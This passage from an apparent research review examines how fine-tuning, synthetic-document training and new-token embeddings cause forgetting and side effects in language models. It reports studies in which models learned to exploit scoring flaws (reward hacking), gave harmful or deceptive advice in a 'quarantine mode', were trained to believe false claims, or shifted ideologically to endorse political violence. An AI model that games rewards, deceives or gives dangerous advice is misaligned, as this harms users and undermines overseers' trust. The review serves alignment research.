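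The best evidence for the objection comes from *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), which varies the learning rate (the size of each training step). Biderman and colleagues compared each method only at the rate that was best for learning, and the 2026 study reproduces their result at such rates. But at a lower rate, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less. If it uses the optimizer from the model's original training, some version of the fully fine-tuned model learns more and forgets less than LoRA.

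*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), by contrast, finds that LoRA loses less of a model's ability to predict ordinary text than full fine-tuning does when both fit the new task equally well. It also finds that LoRA can forget more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates.

An appendix by Lin and colleagues allows a rough matched comparison for new facts. They trained both methods with the same simple optimizer at many learning rates, and two of the resulting models had learned almost the same amount:

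| | New facts (F1) | Natural Questions (F1) | Loss on mathematics text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a noticeable change | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |

The model trained with LoRA kept more factual knowledge but became slightly worse at predicting solutions to mathematics problems, as measured by its loss. With one run of each method, neither difference is conclusive, but the result suggests that the better method may depend on the ability tested.

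These studies suggest that LoRA forgets less in common settings, but it is doubtful that this is inherent to the method. The studies that disagree used different models and optimizers, so the dispute remains open. A convincing comparison would run both methods at many learning rates and plot the best retention each achieves at every level of learning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) finds that LoRA forgets least in 9 of 12 settings, but it doesn't resolve the dispute because it compares LoRA only with other methods that train few parameters. In one of the exceptions, LoRA forgot most after the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate for it.

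LoRA's loss can also be substantial in absolute terms. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA considerably lowered accuracy on earlier material, and penalizing changes that matter for that material recovered about 4 points. The learning rate is an obvious possible explanation for Pletenev and colleagues' results. They used 0.001, five times the highest rate that Lin and colleagues tried for LoRA in their main comparison, and Llama might have learned the same facts with a smaller loss at a lower rate.

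### One text that leaks into other answers

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied the effect of a single new text, which averages over hundreds of facts do not show. They inserted 1,320 short texts into models one at a time, starting from a fresh copy for each. The texts ranged from true statements to fantasy, and each contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". Each model trained on ordinary data in batches of eight, with the new text replacing one of the eight examples in 20 to 40 successive batches.

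One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it by how much the keyword's probability rises after unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

priming = average of (probability after training / probability before)

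The ratio can be large even if the keyword stays rare, since a rise in its probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a score of 100. The researchers therefore also had the model write continuations, and the keyword did appear more often. Priming was much weaker when the theme changed, for example from colours to countries. This suggests that priming is mainly a failure of locality, which a benchmark of general ability could easily miss.

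The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in the new text before training. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, the text usually leaked into other answers, and above that level it leaked very little. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families, and three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce it. For the drosket, one could check before training what probability the model gives "low tide" after "People can cross a drosket only at". A very low probability would suggest that the model may later mention low tide in answers about other bridges.

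To test whether surprise causes priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that primed the most to make their keywords less surprising. For a text that said ripe bananas are vermilion, the new version described a bright red-orange colour before naming it. These "stepping stones" lowered priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statement. Choosing the worst cases could exaggerate the drop, but ordinary rewrites of the texts lowered priming less.

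The second remedy is to cancel the largest 8% of the weight changes after training and keep the rest. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, while the model still remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia as well as before. This is surprising because methods that thin out an update, such as RECT for ROME's edits, usually keep the largest changes. The two findings needn't conflict, since RECT was tested on unrelated tasks after edits and this remedy was tested on priming, but they show that no simple rule about large changes fits every kind of damage.

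Nobody yet knows why surprising texts cause priming. The model may have to change more to learn them, but the evidence for this explanation is mixed. Priming rose together with memorisation during the first training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

### KL divergence as a warning sign

Keyword probability predicts leakage from one text. To predict forgetting more generally, researchers have compared the model's output probabilities before and after training. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the original model's probability for an answer y and π(y) is the trained model's, then:

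KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum covers all possible answers, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the original model gives each of two answers a probability of 50% and training changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. A change to 90% and 10% gives 0.51.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets on other tasks. They trained many versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Some versions learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers, and others by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more probable. At equal performance on the new task, the versions trained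 by reinforcement learning kept more of their scores on six unrelated benchmarks.

A curve based on KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image classifier that the researchers could study more thoroughly. In the classifier, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58%. This agrees with the evidence from direct edits that the size of a weight change poorly predicts the damage.

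Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test cause and effect. Its new task was to answer a picture of an even digit with any even digit, and a picture of an odd digit with any odd digit, so "2" was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They worked out which correct answers would change the network's existing behavior least. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers mattered more than the type of training.

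New facts leave less freedom of this kind. A question about someone's birthplace may have only one right answer, and if the model never gives it, reinforcement learning has no success to reward. Training has to make an improbable answer probable, which requires a large change in the model's output on that question. Training can still be designed to limit changes to the model's other outputs.

Studies from 2026 give the predictor mixed support:

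| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | KL tracked forgetting with one training method but not with another |
| Robust policy optimization | Helpfulness collapsed above a KL of about 0.3 per token |
| Context distillation | The correlation was positive on one dataset and often negative on another |
| GFT | Supervised fine-tuning had the largest KL and forgot most |
| Mechanistic origins | The model with the larger KL forgot less |

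The second of these, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), covers 48 combinations of method, dataset and learning rate, most of which ended between 0.02 and 0.3. It supports using KL to detect severe damage, but not to measure smaller losses precisely. *GFT* (2026) ranks three training methods in the same order as Shenfeld and colleagues, but this is a weak test because many other properties could produce the same ranking.

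The clearest counterexample is *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), where a model trained by reinforcement learning moved further in KL than a supervised one but kept its earlier skills better. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL rose as old skills declined under evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights. Under reinforcement learning, old skills stayed stable over a wide range of KL values.

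*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) comes closest to concept insertion, because its models learn new knowledge. On the KUP dataset, a larger KL was associated with more forgetting of instruction-following and mathematics in both models tested. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, a larger KL was often associated with less forgetting. Each correlation is based on only six training runs, so even a correlation of 0.8 falls just short of significance at the 5% level. A sharp rise in KL is therefore a good reason to stop and test the model, but tests of general ability are still necessary when KL is small.

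## Training on synthetic documents about the concept

Fine-tuning on questions and answers teaches a model to give particular answers. Synthetic document fine-tuning is meant to make a claim part of the model's general knowledge by training it on the kind of text it learned ordinary facts from. A large 2026 experiment found no collapse in general ability after such training, but it could have missed a loss of a few points. The training can also shift a model's beliefs or preferences, which ability benchmarks don't measure.

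### From a description to a training corpus

The method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. For the drosket, it might cover who builds these footbridges, how people check the tide before crossing, and what happens to those who misjudge it. A language model condenses the description into key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, generates specific ideas for each type, and writes several documents per idea. It then critiques and revises every document. The model under study then trains on the documents as ordinary text, predicting each token from those before it.

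The documents have to agree with the description. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step helped a great deal. They later found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the description, so some drafts were inconsistent with it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents for each of a set of false claims. These ranged from invented news to what the researchers call egregious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Four tests measured belief. In the strictest, the model read descriptions of the true and false versions and chose which was more likely. Training succeeded in inserting most claims, but the more a claim contradicted what the model had already learned, the less likely the model was to choose the false version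 in this test. After training on the cube law, Haiku used it to solve a physics problem, but identified the inverse square law as correct when shown both.

In this example, a wrong answer to a question about gravity shows that the insertion worked, but it would count as a lost ability on a benchmark such as MMLU-Pro. Testers should therefore remove the questions that depend on the inserted claim, or score them separately. This is hardly possible for some claims. Wang and colleagues also tried to teach models that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is, and if a model really believed that, almost every arithmetic question would depend on the inserted claim.

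Wang and colleagues write that their models' capabilities and safety were "otherwise unaffected". This refers to the models trained for unlearning, which replaces dangerous knowledge with false information about hazardous topics, and not to the models that learned about gravity. They add that unlearning requires training that causes no loss of ability, whereas some loss is acceptable in a model built for an experiment on misalignment. "Unaffected" is a claim of equivalence, so it needs a named benchmark and a margin, and the statement includes neither.

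Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply models hold such beliefs by testing whether they use the claim in loosely related tasks, keep believing it when challenged, and represent it in their activations as they do real knowledge. For the first test, for example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F had to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. Models trained on synthetic documents often passed all three tests, though not for claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. Models whose weights were edited directly, with methods such as AlphaEdit, largely failed the first test, and models that had the claim only in their prompt tended to abandon it when challenged.

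The challenges matter because a model can act as if a claim is true without believing it. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four types of belief test from Wang and colleagues when its prompt told it to pretend that a false claim about honey was true.

The three criteria that Slocum and colleagues use all measure whether the insertion succeeded, so a model could meet them and still have become worse at programming. But their results affect how to compare losses in general ability between methods. If a direct edit only lets a model repeat a claim, while synthetic documents let it reason with the claim, the two methods haven't inserted the claim equally well, even if the models score the same on a simple recall test.

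### Giving a new token a meaning

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed set of controls for this kind of training. Some training data teach good and bad habits together. To keep a model from carrying the bad habits into normal use, the researchers taught it, before training it on such data, that harmful behaviour belongs to a special mode.

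A new token in the vocabulary, the quarantine token, marks this mode. The researchers gave it a meaning by training all the weights of Nemotron 3 Super, a model from NVIDIA with 120 billion parameters, whereas other work trains only the embedding of a new word. The experiment had four stages:

1. The model trained on 600 million tokens of text. Half were synthetic documents about the quarantine token, and half were text that the model had already seen in its original training.
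2. It learned to hold conversations from 200,000 examples that never mention the token.
3. It trained on about 18,400 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice on medicine, money or extreme sports. The system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) placed the assistant in quarantine mode.
4. The researchers tested the model without the token in the prompt.

The documents in the first stage showed AI systems doing harm in quarantine mode and included comments explaining that the systems behave well outside it. One language model listed 100 types of document and 500 harmful behaviours for each of three topics: risky advice, misuse by malicious people, and "rogue" behaviour such as deception. A second model wrote four documents for each combination of behaviour and document type it received, then rewrote them. This produced about 459,000 documents totalling 262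 million tokens, and some were repeated to reach 300 million.

During this stage, the quarantine token appeared in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict it. When O'Brien and colleagues did train the model to predict it, the final model was markedly more misaligned (it gave more harmful or deceptive answers) and kept slightly less general ability. So whether a model is trained to predict a new token can affect how much general ability it loses.

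### The baselines and the control corpora

Several other versions of the model skipped the documents or trained on different ones:

| Version | Documents in the first stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated baseline | None | Shows what dangerous advice does to a model without any protection |
| Token text without documents | None, but the later system prompts contain the token's name as ordinary text | Shows whether the unusual prompt is enough |
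| Parity | AI systems behave equally well with and without the token | Tests a token that changes nothing |
| Baking | With the token, AI systems relate every question to baking | Tests a token with an irrelevant meaning |
| Golden Gate | With the token, AI systems relate every question to the Golden Gate Bridge | Repeats this test with another topic |

The unusual prompt alone was not enough. The version that had only the token's text gave harmful advice on 49% of new questions like those in its training and had a misalignment rate of 41% on six broader tests. For the version with documents on all three harmful topics, the rates were 21% and 17%, respectively.

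Parity, Baking and Golden Gate are sham insertions. They use the same new token, amount of training and proportion of old text as the real insertion, and differ only in the token's meaning. On average, they lowered the rate on advice by 9.3 points and the rate on the broader tests by 13.3 points, compared with 31.5 and 20.3 points for the documents about harmful behaviour. If both averages refer to the same baseline, the sham documents produced about 30% of the effect on advice and two thirds of the effect on the broader tests. Without these controls, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the concept of quarantine.

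The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. For a test of corpus size, O'Brien and colleagues trained the main version again on the same amount of text but a fresh selection of documents. The new model scored 26% and 19%, compared with 21% and 17% for the original. Their error bars don't include this variation, because they are standard errors over five forms of the dangerous advice, which the assistant gives in plain English, German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse. A complete run took roughly 690 hours of processor time on specialised chips, so repeating it is expensive.

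The method had mixed success. Simply telling the model during the third stage that it was a harmful assistant worked at least as well overall, and the settings that worked for the 120-billion-parameter model did not work reliably for either a smaller or a larger model.

### What the eight benchmarks can rule out

To interpret these results, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' general ability. A model damaged by training often writes incoherent or irrelevant answers, which the judge model does not count as misaligned, so it could look safe because of the damage. If the model's general abilities are intact, damage does not explain why it looks safe.

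They used eight benchmarks and averaged the scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics |
| GSM8K | School mathematics |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions |
| CUTE | Spelling and manipulating the letters in words |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning |
| PopQA | Facts about well-known and obscure subjects |

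On most of these, scores varied little across all the methods and baselines. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that "catastrophic degradations" are not an obvious explanation for the difference in behaviour.

That is enough for their purpose, because the misalignment rates differ by 24 to 28 points and a model would have to be visibly broken for incoherence to explain that gap. But it doesn't show that the insertion did no harm to general ability, since an average over eight benchmarks falls by only one point when a single benchmark falls by eight. Some of the benchmarks are also small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. The error bars again cover only the five forms of advice, so they don't measure how much the scores would change if someone repeated the first stage.

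The timing of the tests also makes a loss harder to detect. Between the synthetic documents and the tests, the model trained on 200,000 conversations, half of which emphasised precise instruction following and a quarter of which were science questions in the style of GPQA. This training could have repaired damage from the first stage, much as preference optimisation restored Llama's ability to follow instructions in *CapTrack*. The loss that remains at the end is the relevant one for a developer who will train the model further anyway, but it doesn't measure the effect of the documents alone.

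The ability benchmarks used a plain system prompt, without the quarantine token. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the misalignment and style tests with the token in the prompt, and misalignment rose to about the level of the version without documents. The ability scores therefore measure the model only when the new concept is inactive, and don't show whether it also does worse at mathematics in quarantine mode.

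The design would still allow a good measurement of losses in general ability. The untreated baseline went through the same conversation training as the other versions, so comparing it with the main version question by question would show how much ability the main version lost in the first stage. Comparing the main version with Parity would then show how much of that loss came from the meaning of the token.

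### How replay limits forgetting

The old text in the first stage is replay. It works by changing what training rewards. If a share r of the training text is old, training minimises:

total loss = (1 − r) × loss on new text + r × loss on old text

At the start, the old text has little effect on the weights, because the model already predicts it about as well as it can. Once training on the new text has changed the weights and made those predictions worse, gradient descent on the old text starts to move the weights back.

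A model with a single weight x shows the trade-off between learning new text and retaining old text. Suppose the loss is x² on the old text and (x − 1)² on the new text, so the old loss is lowest at x = 0 and the new loss at x = 1. If the model starts at 0 and trains only on new text, it ends at 1, and the old loss rises from 0 to 1. If half the training data is replayed old text, the model ends at 0.5 and both losses are 0.25. If a tenth is replayed, it ends at 0.9, where the new loss is only 0.01 but the old loss is 0.81.

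Real models have billions of weights, and many different settings of those weights may fit the new text equally well. Replay can then steer training towards a setting that also fits the old text, with little loss of learning, instead of only trading learning for retention. This becomes harder the more the new text contradicts the old. A new law of gravity, for example, contradicts far more than an invented footbridge does.

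O'Brien and colleagues chose equal shares because earlier work had suggested that replay stabilises training and reduces forgetting. They did not vary the share, so we can't tell from their results whether 10% replay would have been enough or whether replay was necessary. They also used a very low learning rate, one millionth, which may have protected the model by itself.

All 300 million tokens of replayed old text came from a collection on formal logic with about 128 million tokens, so the model saw each document 2.3 times on average. Replay directly protects only what the replayed text contains. Text on formal logic may well help preserve reasoning, but there is less reason to expect it to preserve the obscure facts in PopQA or the ability to answer in Hindi.

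Other experiments don't settle how much replay a model needs either. In the LoRA experiments by Pletenev and colleagues, a little replay protected some abilities, but a lot kept the model from learning many of the new facts. In *CapTrack*, replay gave no consistent benefit. To find the right amount, researchers would have to keep the new documents and the learning rate fixed, vary the share of replay from zero upwards, and measure both insertion success and general ability each time. They would also need to control for the total amount of training, since adding replay increases it.

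### What ability benchmarks miss

Even a model that keeps all its benchmark scores may have changed in other ways. Training on false claims, for example, may blur a model's internal distinction between true and false statements. A probe can measure this distinction. It is a simple formula that reads a model's activations and estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an informal experiment, two Llama-3 models trained on synthetic documents for three of the egregious falsehoods from Wang and colleagues, and the probe then assessed 40 plain statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China. These are the average results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

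| Training text | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking tips | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that varies with location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Neutral dialogues about air travel | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant dialogues | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Correct mathematics | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

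The gap narrowed after training on each false claim and stayed the same after training on the two sets of dialogues. It also narrowed after training on the mathematics text, by more than it did after training on the false baking tips. The comparison with the dialogues suggests that falsehood narrows the gap, but the mathematics result means that a change of subject or format may explain part of the effect. The number of documents also differed, from 40,000 for baking to 80,000 for the claim about mathematics, and the gap narrowed more for claims with more documents. A better control would use the same number of synthetic documents, in the same style, about a true fact.

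A smaller gap also doesn't by itself show that the models lost ability. The averages for true and false statements remained far apart, and the probe measures activations, not answers. It would take a separate test to show whether the models answered more questions wrongly.

Fine-tuning can also shift a model's opinions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics with a left-wing or right-wing slant. The answers were factually defensible and passed content moderation. The model's views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste moved in the same political direction as the training data, while its accuracy on GSM8K stayed within 1 point of the original. Some outputs were extreme, including endorsements of political violence. Putting the same examples in the prompt shifted the model's views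 in the same direction, but by less.

The shift in the model's outlook persisted when Graham and colleagues mixed generic data into the training, so replaying ordinary text may preserve a model's abilities without preventing such shifts. The experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this, since surprising keywords leaked into unrelated answers even though most of the training data were ordinary.

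Training on synthetic documents may change a model's opinions less broadly than training on conversations does. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations changed their behaviour on a separate test of gender bias. Models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed their attitude only on directly related questions, not on loosely related ones or in later tasks. The experiments also differed in topic, so format may not be the only cause.

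Training on documents can change a model's behaviour. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, without showing any examples of it. The models then exploited such flaws more often or less often, depending on the documents. Anthropic uses such effects as one step in aligning Claude, by training it on synthetic documents about good conduct.

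The quarantine token also changed the model's answers to a personality questionnaire, an effect that no ability benchmark would show. O'Brien and colleagues found that the main version scored low on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism without the token in the prompt, but near the top of the scale on all three with it. Words similar in meaning to the token also raised the rate of harmful advice, though by less than the token did. A prompt that placed the assistant in "quarantine mode", in ordinary words, raised the rate from 21% to 51%, and "sandbox mode" raised it to 38%. None of these prompts raised it before the model had trained on the dangerous advice. This spread to related words is a failure of locality, since the behaviour was supposed to depend on the token alone.

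### Whether a changed outlook is a collateral cost

There is a good case for counting changes in a model's outlook as well as lost ability. Someone who inserts a fact about food safety wants the rest of the model unchanged, and a new political slant may matter more to users than a one-point drop in a mathematics score. A shift in outlook, like lost ability, can also spoil an experiment, because a researcher may mistake it for reasoning from the inserted claim.

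The argument against counting changed opinions as a loss is that people don't agree on which changes make a model worse. A lower benchmark score does show that the model has become worse, because the questions have correct answers. Adding a shift to the political left or right to a drop in accuracy would produce a number that nobody could interpret. Some changes of opinion are also what the insertion was meant to produce. For example, a model that learns of serious abuses in factory farming and then judges the industry more harshly has drawn a reasonable conclusion.

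It therefore seems best to count only lost ability as collateral cost and to report changes of outlook alongside it, with the same sham insertions and attention to noise. If a question has a right answer, though, a changed answer should count as collateral cost. For example, Graham and colleagues found that training on food safety made models agree more often with users who held false beliefs about health. Those answers are wrong, even though they would not lower a score in school mathematics.

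## Teaching a new word to a frozen model

Neologism learning trains only the new token's embedding and leaves every existing weight frozen, unlike the training that gave the quarantine token its meaning. The model should therefore behave exactly as before when the new word is absent, and it does under three conditions that not every study meets. The model can still lose ability when the word is in the prompt, and measurements so far are too coarse to rule out a moderate loss.

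### Training a single vector

Hewitt and colleagues introduced the method in February 2025 on a model with 2 billion parameters, and Hewitt and colleagues tested it more thoroughly that October on one with 4 billion. In these later experiments, each training question ends with a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. It comes with a preferred answer that has the intended property and a rejected answer that doesn't. Training minimises:

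loss = −log σ(β(a − b)) − log σ(βa)

Here a is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, and b is the corresponding change for the rejected answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β was 0.2 in the February experiments.

The first term falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, but this can happen while both become less probable. If a is −10 and b is −30, the first term is only 0.02, although the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less probable. The second term is 2.1, so it pushes the probability of the preferred answer back up. When Hewitt and colleagues left it out in early experiments, both answers lost probability and the model's text degenerated. A badly trained word can therefore ruin a model's writing without changing any of its original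 weights, though only in answers to prompts that contain the word.

In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) train the embedding on definitions instead of example answers. They take several paragraphs that define a concept, replace each mention of it with the new token, and train the embedding to make the paragraphs more probable. This seems better suited to a noun like "drosket", but it taught new facts poorly. They trained one token on a 35-page article about an invented landmark in Montevideo, the Austral Tower. The model then treated the token as a famous tower in Uruguay and could use it in analogies, but often got the architect, date or height wrong. A drosket token trained this way might convey "some kind of bridge by the sea" and lose the detail about low tide.

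### When the new word is absent

A model computes next-token probabilities from its weights and the tokens it has received. If the weights, the way ordinary text splits into tokens, and the list of possible next tokens all stay the same, the model's output on that text must stay the same.

Comparing the weights before and after training is an easy way to check that the original weights stayed frozen, and it is safer than relying on the training code. Sastre and Rosá set the gradient to zero for every embedding except the new one, but weight decay, a common setting that shrinks trained weights slightly at each step, could still alter the other embeddings.

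The spelling of a new word affects whether ordinary text is still split into the same tokens. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the vocabulary of GPT-2, which had previously split these names into pieces. Any existing text that mentions Frodo is then tokenized differently. The tokens next to a new word can change as well. In "Aragorn told Frodo", the token for "told" included the space before it until the names were added, but not afterwards. *Adding new tokens while preserving tokenization of adjacent tokens*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, describes a similar change to a full stop after a new word. A tokenizer that searches for the new string first could also find a short one such as "ket" inside "market". A spelling that never occurs in ordinary text, such as "~short", avoids these problems.

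The remaining condition is that the model can't write the new token itself. If it can, the token takes a share q of the probability at each step, and every other token w loses that proportion of its own:

new probability of w = (1 − q) × old probability of w

q = eˢ / (Z + eˢ)

Here s is the score that the model gives the new token, and Z is the sum of e^score over all the old tokens. The new token's share can be very large. After Hewitt added the three names to the smallest GPT-2 without training them, the model continued "Dogs are great because they are" with only "Aragorn" and "Frodo". This model gives all its old tokens strongly negative scores, so a new token whose embedding is close to zero scores higher than all of them, at about zero. The larger GPT-2 that Hewitt examined did not have this problem.

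To fix this, Hewitt starts the new embedding as the average of all existing ones. He proves that q is then at most about 1/n for a vocabulary of n tokens, or 0.002% for 50,000 tokens. But this limit holds only until training changes the embedding. Some models use the same vector to read a token and to score it as output, so training the word as input also changes how often the model writes it. Hewitt and colleagues noticed in their October experiments that trained embeddings could become unusually long. The score is a product of the embedding and the model's activations, so a longer vector can score much higher.

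Even a small share matters in long answers. Suppose the model gives the new token a probability of 0.1% at every step. A word that had a probability of 40% now has 39.96%, which is a negligible change. But if the model samples 500 tokens, the chance that the new token appears at least once is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Once the new word appears in the text, everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. In practice q would vary, and would probably be highest where the new word fits the topic.

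Many benchmarks would fail to detect this, because all the old tokens lose the same proportion of their probability and so keep their ranking. A multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of the options would give the same score as before, even though the model might insert a stray word in four out of ten long answers. A test in which the model always picks the most probable token would also give the same score, as long as the new token never ranks first.

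Both papers by Hewitt and colleagues block the model from writing the new token. The February paper does this by setting the token's score to minus infinity, which makes q zero. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, did not block it, and they don't report how often it appeared in answers to ordinary questions. *Concept Tokens* doesn't mention blocking. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, train an output vector so that the model can write the new token, then remove both of the token's vectors before deployment.

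A model blocked from writing "drosket" can interpret a question about droskets, but it can't answer with the word when someone asks what to call a footbridge that people can cross only at low tide.

If all three conditions hold, the only remaining differences should be the rounding effects that also appear when an unchanged model runs twice. In the protein experiment, for instance, adding thousands of untrained tokens did not change which exam questions the model got right. The guarantee ends once someone uses the word. In a conversation, the word stays in the text that the model receives, so it can change later answers, even unrelated ones.

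### New words compared with LoRA

Park and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a new word and fine-tuning. They taught Mistral 7B Instruct two concepts. The word "~short" meant an answer of under 50 words, and "~kidmode" meant an answer for a child in grade school. For each concept, they trained one embedding, which has 4,096 numbers, and, separately, a rank-8 LoRA, which has 3,407,872. Both methods used the same 1,030 questions, answer pairs and loss, except that the LoRA prompts did not contain the new word.

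They measured success as the share of the gap that a method closed between the original model and the training answers:

gap closed = (score − original score) / (score of training answers − original score)

These are the results on 300 new questions:

| | Average length | Gap closed | Child-friendliness (1–10) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 303.1 words | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Training answers | 41.2 words | 100% | 7.5 | 100% |
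| Instruction in plain English | 54.7 words | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| New word | 53.0 words | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 346.3 words | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 81.7 words | 84.5% | 4.1 | 23.4% |

The new word did better than LoRA on both concepts, but the LoRA result for length is misleading. On some questions, the model with LoRA repeated the same sentences until it reached the 2,000-token limit. Its median answer still had only 75.5 words, which closes 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for good LoRA settings, so the comparison shows only that the new word did better than untuned LoRA. The amount of training also differed. According to their list of settings, "~kidmode" trained for ten passes through the data and its LoRA counterpart for five.

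To check whether the answers had become worse in other ways, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate each answer's accuracy and relevance from 1 to 10. The median was 9 for every method, and they call most of the differences insignificant. The original model's answers had the highest average score. Answers with one new word came next, ahead of those from LoRA and the plain instruction, and answers with both new words scored lowest.

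These ratings show that a new word doesn't make answers obviously bad, but they are weak evidence that it doesn't harm general ability. LoRA also had a median of 9 even though some of its answers repeated endlessly, so a median of 9 doesn't rule out serious failures in a minority of answers. A short, fluent answer with a subtle error could also easily get a 9. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had written the training answers too, and it may give higher ratings to text that resembles its own. Park and colleagues used no second judge and no standard benchmark with known correct answers.

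They also argue that a new word leaves the model's normal behaviour available, while a fine-tuned model can only answer in the new way. This is true while the LoRA is attached, but an operator can detach it and recover the original model. The new word's practical advantage is that a user can type it to switch the concept on for one question. Training the word involved 832 times fewer parameters than training the LoRA, but each pass took only 37 to 39% less time because the gradient still has to pass through the whole network to reach the embedding. If "~kidmode" really needed twice as many passes, its training took longer in total than LoRA's.

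### Other measurements with the word in use

In October, Hewitt and colleagues measured fluency and instruction following for five more complex concepts, such as references to islands or to payments. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on the concept, on fluency and on following the user's instruction. With the new word in the prompt, fluency averaged between 1.97 and 2.00. Instruction following averaged between 1.83 and 1.93 for four of the concepts, but only 1.56 for payments.

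The results table has no separate instruction score for the model without the word, so the loss is unknown. The nearest comparison is with answers the model wrote when the prompt described the concept in English. Their overall scores, which combine all three ratings, were within 0.03 points of the new word's on four concepts and 0.18 points higher on payments. For most of these concepts, the embedding seems to cause about as much loss as the description does. But the scores are so close to the maximum of 2 that they could hardly show a small difference.

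Sastre and Rosá tested whether a model still follows the rest of its prompt when the prompt includes a newly taught token. They taught Llama 3.1 8B a token for "recasting", a technique in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence with the mistakes corrected. They then prompted the model to correct mistakes this way and to ask a short follow-up question. With the token, 98% of 306 replies included a follow-up question. When the prompt contained the full definitions instead, 63% did.

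The token can have reduced the rate of follow-up questions by at most 2 points here, even if the original model always asked one. The comparison with the definitions is less fair, because the two methods did not teach the technique equally well. When the pupil had made a mistake, the model recast the sentence 94% of the time with the definitions and 62% with the token. A shorter set of definitions that also produced 62% might have interfered less with the follow-up questions. Both methods also made the model correct sentences that had no mistakes, 90% of the time with the definitions and 54% with the token, compared with 8% when the prompt did not mention corrections.

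Their other experiment comes closest to a test of general ability. They trained a token on definitions of "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make up, and asked 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several facts. Only the system prompt varied:

| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
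| Do not generate [token] | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
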